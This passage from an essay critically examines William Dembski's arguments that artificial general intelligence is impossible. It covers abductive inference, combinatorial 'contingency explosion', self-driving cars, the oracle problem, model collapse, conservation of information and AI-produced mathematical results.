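It also covers only work that people can do at a computer. Dembski sets a harder test, inspired by Elon Musk's plans for the humanoid robot Optimus: a robot that speaks English, drives safely, learns new board games, shows appropriate facial expressions, plays musical instruments, paints, sculpts, and does plumbing and electrical work. He says such a robot would take us a long way toward AGI. Existing software can manage the conversation and the board games. Nobody seems to have shown one robot that does the whole list, and a score on remote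 work is little evidence of how soon anybody will.

Since Dembski's definition of AGI covers only cognitive ability, a robot that failed at the violin because of clumsy fingers might still qualify as AGI. But a plumber looking for a leak in an unfamiliar old house has to think as well as use her hands, so a machine that couldn't work out where the leak was would lack some human cognitive ability.

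### Inferring the best explanation

Dembski used to name a more specific thing that machines would never do, which was abductive inference. In his posts on Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he endorsed Larson's claim that AI had no way to perform it and that no combination of deduction and induction would produce it. Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021) gives his own reasons.

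Dembski argued that we have no clue how to program abduction, because we have no clue how to program the sense of relevance it requires. If documents vanish from your safe deposit box at the bank, a corrupt official or a greedy relative may have taken them. They may also have burst into flames, aliens may have taken them, or you may have hidden them yourself and have amnesia. The list of possible explanations never ends, and new evidence removes some while suggesting others. Yet a person sees at once that the bank official is worth investigating and the local zookeeper isn't.

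He backed this up with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which he took to show that any consistent set of statements has infinitely many models. (It applies to first-order theories with at least one infinite model.) But a model in logic is any collection of objects that makes the statements true, not an explanation of why they are true, so the theorem adds nothing to the example of the bank.

A more basic problem is that if data never single out one explanation for computers, they don't for people either. People cope because they already have expectations, for instance about bank officials and zookeepers, so a computer with similar expectations could cope too. Dembski assumed that a programmer would have to write these in by hand, because he believed that everything a computer knows "needs to be painstakingly programmed". Language models learned such expectations from text, without anyone working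 out how to program relevance.

By September 2023 Dembski had changed his mind. ChatGPT had chosen sensibly between two explanations he gave it, but colleagues objected that real abduction means coming up with the explanation yourself. So he made up a story without an explanation and published the results in *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence* (Mind Matters, 2023). In the story, Fred, a concert pianist, is playing in his friend Joe's bar when he suddenly has to stop. Joe puts a gun to his head. Fred is startled, thanks him and goes on playing, and nobody in the bar minds.

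Dembski asked ChatGPT to explain a story in which Joe uses a gun to scare away Fred's hiccups, but the story didn't mention the hiccups. ChatGPT first suggested that Fred had a rare medical condition that made him freeze until something frightened him. When Dembski gave it the word "hiccups" as a hint, it explained the whole story, including why the crowd was amused. Google's Bard got the same hint and still could not explain why Joe thought a gun would help. Dembski wrote that he now found it hard to deny that ChatGPT could make inferences to the best explanation.

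Dembski's test was fairly generous to ChatGPT. ChatGPT didn't mention hiccups until he did, and the answer was probably in its training data, since the story is a version of an old puzzle in which a barman pulls a gun on a customer who asks for water. Someone who still held Dembski's 2021 view could have dismissed the result for either reason, and it is to his credit that he didn't.

Dembski gave up the claim that computers can't do this and most likely never will, but he still held that people do it in a more impressive way. A friend had suggested that ChatGPT might be weighing far more hypotheses than a person can hold in mind, much as a chess program examines millions of positions. Dembski found the comparison apt, and added that humans deserve the praise because they "do so much more with so much less", which is the poverty of the stimulus again. His argument had shifted from what machines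 can't do to how efficiently they do it, and chess programs beat all human players without being efficient in that sense.

### The contingency explosion

Dembski also co-wrote a mathematical argument about generality. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) argue that as a system becomes more complex, it faces too many possible situations for anyone to check them all. They measure complexity by the number of sensors and the number of environmental features that affect performance.

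Their example is a washing machine with two sensors, one that reads the load as light or heavy and one that reads the water as mild or dirty. The readings have four possible combinations, which they call contingencies. Each possible design either works or fails in each contingency, so there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns of success and failure, and only one is success in all four. With A sensors that each have s possible readings, and E environmental features that each have t possible settings, the number of contingencies is sᴬ × tᴱ. If all four numbers are 5, there are 9,765,625 contingencies.

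| Two-way sensors | Contingencies if readings interact | Contingencies if each sensor acts alone | Patterns of success and failure if readings interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | about 6.7 × 10³¹⁵⁶⁵² |

Haug and colleagues make clear that the explosion is a worst case, in which every combination of readings matters and the designer knows nothing about the task. If each sensor acts independently, the count grows only in proportion to the number of sensors, although the environmental features still multiply it. Expertise and testing also help, since someone who knows the worst detergent for a washing machine needn't try the others.

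Their own example of image recognition shows that the count is a poor measure of difficulty. They calculate that a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 768¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁸⁵⁴, possible versions. They get 768 by multiplying 256 brightness levels by three colours, but each pixel in an ordinary digital image has a separate level for red, green and blue, which gives 256³ options per pixel and about 10⁷²²⁴⁷ pictures. Neural networks can still recognise objects in pictures because nearly all of those pictures are meaningless noise and the rest have a lot in common. Human eyes have far more than ten thousand light-sensitive cells, so if the count ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule it out in humans.

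The article concludes only that AGI would eventually involve contingency counts that are "difficult to address". In a podcast reported by Mind Matters (2021), Marks made the stronger claim that the ways for things to go wrong grow exponentially as complexity grows. This claim drops the worst-case assumption and treats every contingency as a failure. Still, the article gives good reasons to test complex systems carefully. One of its examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

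### Virtual railroads

One way to reduce the number of contingencies a machine faces is to change its environment. Dembski takes an example from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, in which Tesla's engineers repeatedly failed to get a car to drive itself along a difficult road in Los Angeles. The car managed it after they arranged for lane markers to be painted on the road, and Dembski credits the markers rather than the software.

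Dembski worries that this will happen everywhere. Governments could fill roads with sensors and perfect markings, and ban human drivers from them, until cars were in effect running on rails. Marks calls the result a "virtual railroad". Dembski describes this kind of success with Bertrand Russell's phrase "theft over honest toil". He also asks what would become of the back roads of West Virginia, where Marks grew up.

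Dembski illustrates honest toil with driving in Moldova, where there are few clear rules about who goes first. An American acquaintance asked his guide how drivers there avoided hitting one another, and the guide answered, "eye contact." Dembski first told the story in Mind Matters' *Automated Driving and Other Failures of AI* (2021), where he also wrote that level 5 automation, in which a car never needs human guidance, seemed to be getting further out of reach as machine learning improved.

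Waymo, which Dembski mentions in passing, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, carrying paying passengers on public streets shared with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. The margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare, and the figures come from the company. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology was moving out of reach.

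Waymo partly supports the railroad comparison. It maps streets in detail before it serves them, keeps its cars inside chosen areas, and has remote staff who can advise a car when its software can't work out what to do. This is level 4 automation, which falls short of the promised car that can drive anywhere. But the limits that play the role of rails are in the software, and the city didn't have to rebuild its streets or remove its human drivers.

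Eye contact is a smaller obstacle for self-driving cars than it sounds, because drivers also read one another's intentions from how the cars move. A driver who creeps forward, for example, is claiming a turn, and software can both notice and make such moves. Safety figures from American cities don't show whether that would be enough in Moldova.

Changing the environment isn't always theft, either. People have been rebuilding roads for human drivers for more than a century, with asphalt, signs and traffic lights, and clear lane markings help people as well as Teslas. Dembski has a better case about roads that would exclude human drivers altogether, because people would lose the use of those roads so that the machine could succeed. But that is an objection to a transport policy, and it would apply equally to cars that could drive themselves perfectly in Moldova.

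## Can a machine produce anything new?

Dembski's third argument is that machines cannot be creative by themselves. He says AI systems need a steady supply of new information from people and would deteriorate without it. He calls this the oracle problem and considers it "the death knell for AGI", because a machine that always needs people can never supersede them.

### Oracles old and new

The word "oracle" comes from Alan Turing. Some problems, such as deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, have no algorithm that solves every case. In his 1938 doctoral dissertation, Turing imagined a machine that could get the right answers to such questions from an outside source. He called the source an oracle and said little about it except that it could not be a machine. Nobody expects to build one, but mathematicians use the idea to compare how hard problems are, since even a machine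 with an oracle for the stopping problem can't solve the stopping problem for machines with the same oracle.

Dembski uses the word "oracle" broadly. His examples include a source of tomorrow's share prices, the muse whom Homer asks to sing of Achilles' anger, God guiding a believer, and the people whose writing goes into language models. He also counts inspiration, and his best example is the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and lay awake as ideas collided and combined, and by morning he had shown that such functions did exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, he saw that the transformations behind them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the result when he got home.

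Dembski wants people to take this testimony seriously, but Poincaré's also includes an explanation. In *Mathematical Creation* (1908), where he tells the story, Poincaré attributed such insights to unconscious work, which he believed was productive only after a period of conscious effort. When an insight arrives without warning, it shows that the thinker couldn't observe where it came from, which would be true whether the source was a hidden computation or a message from beyond.

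The wider meaning also makes the problem less serious. Turing's oracle supplies answers that no machine could work out, so a machine that needed one could never manage without it. A language model that needs new text merely needs something to learn from, as people do. Dembski expects AGI to thrive alone, like Aristotle's God, who contemplates only himself. His definition of AGI doesn't require that, and a physicist locked in an empty room wouldn't thrive either. A machine that got its information from telescopes and laboratory robots would still depend on the world, but not on people.

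### Averages and dimensions

Dembski says there are sound mathematical reasons for the oracle problem. A neural network works with fixed-length lists of numbers, which mathematicians treat as points in a space with one dimension for each number. He claims that every output is a convex combination of a fixed set of points, meaning a weighted average with no negative weights, and that the outputs therefore converge on "a point of mediocrity" in the middle. He thinks creativity adds a dimension at right angles to the existing ones.

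A tiny network provides a counterexample to the claim about averages. It takes one number, x, and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each term is a standard component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is 0 + 1 = 1 at x = −1 and 1 + 0 = 1 at x = 1. Every weighted average of those two outputs is 1, but the network outputs 0 at x = 0, halfway between the two inputs, and 5 at x = 5. Engineers include components that bend the output in this way because without them a network could represent only straight lines and flat surfaces.

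Dembski may have in mind two places where language models take averages. In attention layers, the model updates its representation of each word with a weighted average of information from other words, but nonlinear layers then transform the result. At the end, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Every list of probabilities is a convex combination of certainties, including one that gives 99% to the next symbol of a proof that nobody has found, so this property does not push the model towards spreading probability evenly.

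A finite number of dimensions also doesn't rule out new texts. Poincaré wrote up his discovery in familiar letters and symbols, without adding a dimension. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens, and hardly any of them can have been in its training data. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so the count shows that new texts are possible but not whether a machine can find the good ones.

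### Training on its own output

Dembski predicts that attempts to have models teach themselves will end in "self-cannibalism", which Mind Matters calls digital inbreeding. He cites Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov, Yiren Zhao and colleagues (2023), who named the effect model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion*. They trained a small language model with 125 million parameters further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process.

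The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any real text, their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. Dembski quotes only the abstract, which includes the phrase "irreversible defects" but omits the result with the retained data.

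The same thing happens with a simple bell curve if you draw 100 numbers from it, estimate its centre and spread, draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and keep repeating the process. Rare values are often missing from a sample, so the next curve tends to be narrower. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance shrinks by 1% a round on average, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds.

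This design discards the old data at each generation, which is unnecessary. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with keeping them and adding the new. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the hundredth has 100 times the error of the first. If the data accumulate instead, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and the error never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first generation's. In their experiments, language models and image generators also collapsed when the data were replaced, but not when they accumulated.

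Checking the output also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob, Yang and colleagues (2024) had models summarise news and compute matrix eigenvalues. Training on unfiltered output made the models worse, but a checker that picked out the better outputs could prevent this even if it made mistakes. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that with an imperfect checker, the early gains level off and may reverse, because the model learns the checker's errors.

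Dembski could call the checker an oracle, and in his broad sense he would be right, but it doesn't have to be a person. The game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and made random moves at first. It played itself, searching ahead with a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. After each game, its training adjusted the network to predict the final result and the moves that the search had preferred. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero trained on 44 million of its own games and then beat the chess program Stockfish by 155 wins to 6, with 839 draws. AlphaZero learned only from its own output, and it improved because the rules of chess determined who had won each game.

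Language models can learn in a similar way when a program can check their answers. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to a correct answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported that this raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. People had supplied those problems and answers, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own programming puzzles and run code to check its solutions. That model had still first learned from human text.

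So Dembski is wrong that a model that learns from itself must eventually fail. His worry has more force for novels or philosophy, where no program can check which attempts succeeded and the model's own judgments may be the only guide.

### Conservation of information

If a checker guides a machine to good answers, where did the checker get its information? Dembski has asked questions like this about evolution for some 25 years, and he answers them with a principle he calls conservation of information. He set out the mathematics in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012). If a blind search finds its target with probability p and an assisted search finds it with probability q, the assistance has added log₂(q/p) bits of information. Under his theorem, a search chosen at random will do that well with probability at most p/q.

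Suppose there are 1,024 boxes, one of which holds a prize, and you may open only one. Blind choice succeeds with probability p = 1/1024. A tip that raises this to q = 1/2 is worth log₂(512) = 9 bits. Other possible tips favour other boxes. If the tips taken together favour no box, their average rate of success is 1/1024. If more than one in 512 gave you an even chance, the average would be higher, so a random tip is that good with probability at most 1/512. The probability of finding such a tip and then succeeding with it is therefore at most 1/512 × 1/2 = 1/1024, the same as the probability of success by blind choice.

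Dembski's example understates the chance of getting the desired item by first choosing a machine. He wants item 6 out of six and considers six machines, each of which delivers a different item half the time and each of the other five a tenth of the time. The probability of picking the right machine and then getting item 6 is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so he concludes that looking for a machine has lowered the chance of success. But the other five machines sometimes deliver item 6 too, which adds 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12. The total is 1/6, the same as the chance of rolling a 6 on a die.

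Dembski uses the principle to argue for intelligent design. If natural selection finds working proteins that blind chance would never find, it must have drawn on information from somewhere, and he thinks that information originally came from an intelligence. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares the principle to the second law of thermodynamics, because both rule out certain outcomes.

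The argument's weak point is its assumption that a search is chosen at random. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, attacked a similar assumption in Dembski's earlier work, which used the "no free lunch" theorems. These theorems show that no search method beats blind search on average over all possible problems. Häggström (2005) pointed out in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that this average gives every possible fitness landscape the same weight, and that in nearly all of them the fitness of neighbouring points is unrelated. In such a landscape, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and given the human mutation rate we would all be dead. In real landscapes, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, which lets a step-by-step search work.

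Dembski and Robert Marks wrote a reply, which Häggström answered (*Häggström*, The Panda's Thumb, 2007). Dembski gives a fuller defence in *New Dembski-Marks Paper* (2009), where he appeals to Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which says to treat possibilities as equally likely if you know nothing about them. The mathematician Peter Olofsson objected in the comments that a card player gives every card the same chance because she knows the deck has been shuffled. If she knew nothing about the deck, it might be in perfect order.

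Dembski's second reply, which he repeated in ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), is that even if the mountain of fitness has gentle slopes, most possible mountains are sheer, so something must explain why this one isn't. Häggström had already answered that ordinary physical laws explain it, because under them like causes tend to have like effects. Dembski can ask where those laws came from, but that amounts to asking why the universe is orderly, and the theorem can't be used to calculate how probable an orderly universe was. Olofsson's objection seems decisive here, since not knowing how the laws arose is no reason to think that all possible laws were equally likely.

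In his 2025 interview on the Mind Matters News podcast, Dembski used conservation of information only against Darwinism, and based his case against AGI on how much data the machines need and how narrow they are. He applied the principle to AI in ID the Future's *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information* (January 2026), saying it shows that systems learning from themselves "can't" become superintelligent. He also endorsed Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that a computing machine has no pretensions to originate anything.

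Even if the principle is true, it doesn't support that conclusion. That a successful search needs information doesn't imply that the information must come from people. The principle also compares searches with the same number of tries, and computers are very good at making more tries. Someone allowed to open 512 of the 1,024 boxes has an even chance of finding the prize without any tip, provided she can recognise it.

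Dembski's best example of smuggled information is WEASEL, Richard Dawkins's program for evolving a line of *Hamlet* from random letters. The line has 28 characters, so there are about 10⁴⁰ possibilities, but the program finds it in about 40 or 50 steps because it compares every attempt with the finished line. Dembski is right that the program already contained the answer. A program that checks proofs is different because it contains the rules of logic but no proof of the theorem in question. Critics on the Peaceful Science forum make a related point in *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, asking how programmers could smuggle in an answer they don't know.

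### The mathematics of 2026

In the same January episode, Dembski suggested that anyone who thought language models might be creative could test one by asking it to prove a new theorem that would earn the user tenure. He said he was being "a bit facetious".

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a transformation of space given by polynomials scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomials will undo it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July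 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was until then perhaps the most famous open problem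 in mathematics.

In the idol essay, Dembski says that the oracle problem is not about who created the models or supplied their data, and that it begins once all that work is done. He has therefore ruled out the reply that people built these systems and trained them on human mathematics.

Dembski could also say that people posed the problems. That is a better reply, because choosing good questions is a large part of mathematics, and Erdős is famous largely for his. But the people who posed the Jacobian conjecture didn't have the information that distinguishes the counterexample from all the other polynomial maps. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture since 1939, and many had tried to prove it true.

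A third reply is that a proof only draws out what the axioms already imply. The biologist Peter Medawar meant something like this when he wrote of a "Law of Conservation of Information" in 1984. In that sense, neither the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor any of Poincaré's proofs contains anything new. If Poincaré's discovery on the omnibus was creative, "new" has to mean new to mathematicians, and the results of 2026 are also new in that sense.

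They don't show that AI could carry on mathematics for a century without people. Answering one prompt unaided is very different from deciding what is worth proving next, and proofs are unusually easy to check. Dembski's prediction about machines operating entirely without people therefore remains untested, but his stated reason for it, that they "can't output anything fundamentally new", has not held up.

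### The radio and the symphony

Dembski recognizes that his argument also applies to people. If creativity needs an oracle, they must have one too, and he believes they do. He compares people to a radio, which plays a symphony it didn't compose, and argues that they are conduits for information from elsewhere. A purely mechanistic world would have no such source, but he denies that the world is mechanistic and says that quantum indeterminacy can't rule out information from transcendent sources.

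Quantum physics does not rule out a transcendent source acting through quantum events in the brain, but that does not show that this happens. Quantum physics also gives no reason why only people should receive the source's signal. Some computers take random numbers from quantum events, so a source that can act through such events in a brain could presumably act through them in a chip too.

Dembski therefore needs some other difference between people and machines. In ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), he says that information can be traced back to an intelligence that created it and needs no further explanation of that kind. He names God, ourselves and angels as candidates. This doesn't fit well with the radio, which creates nothing, but either way he exempts human minds from the accounting for information that he applies to machines.

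Computational reductionists deny that exemption. They think a brain is a physical system working on what it has inherited, sensed and remembered, and they would say that Poincaré's discovery came from years of studying mathematics and two weeks of failed attempts. Dembski may be right that they are mistaken about the brain, but he can't use the oracle problem to prove it, because the problem distinguishes people from machines only if the reductionists are wrong.
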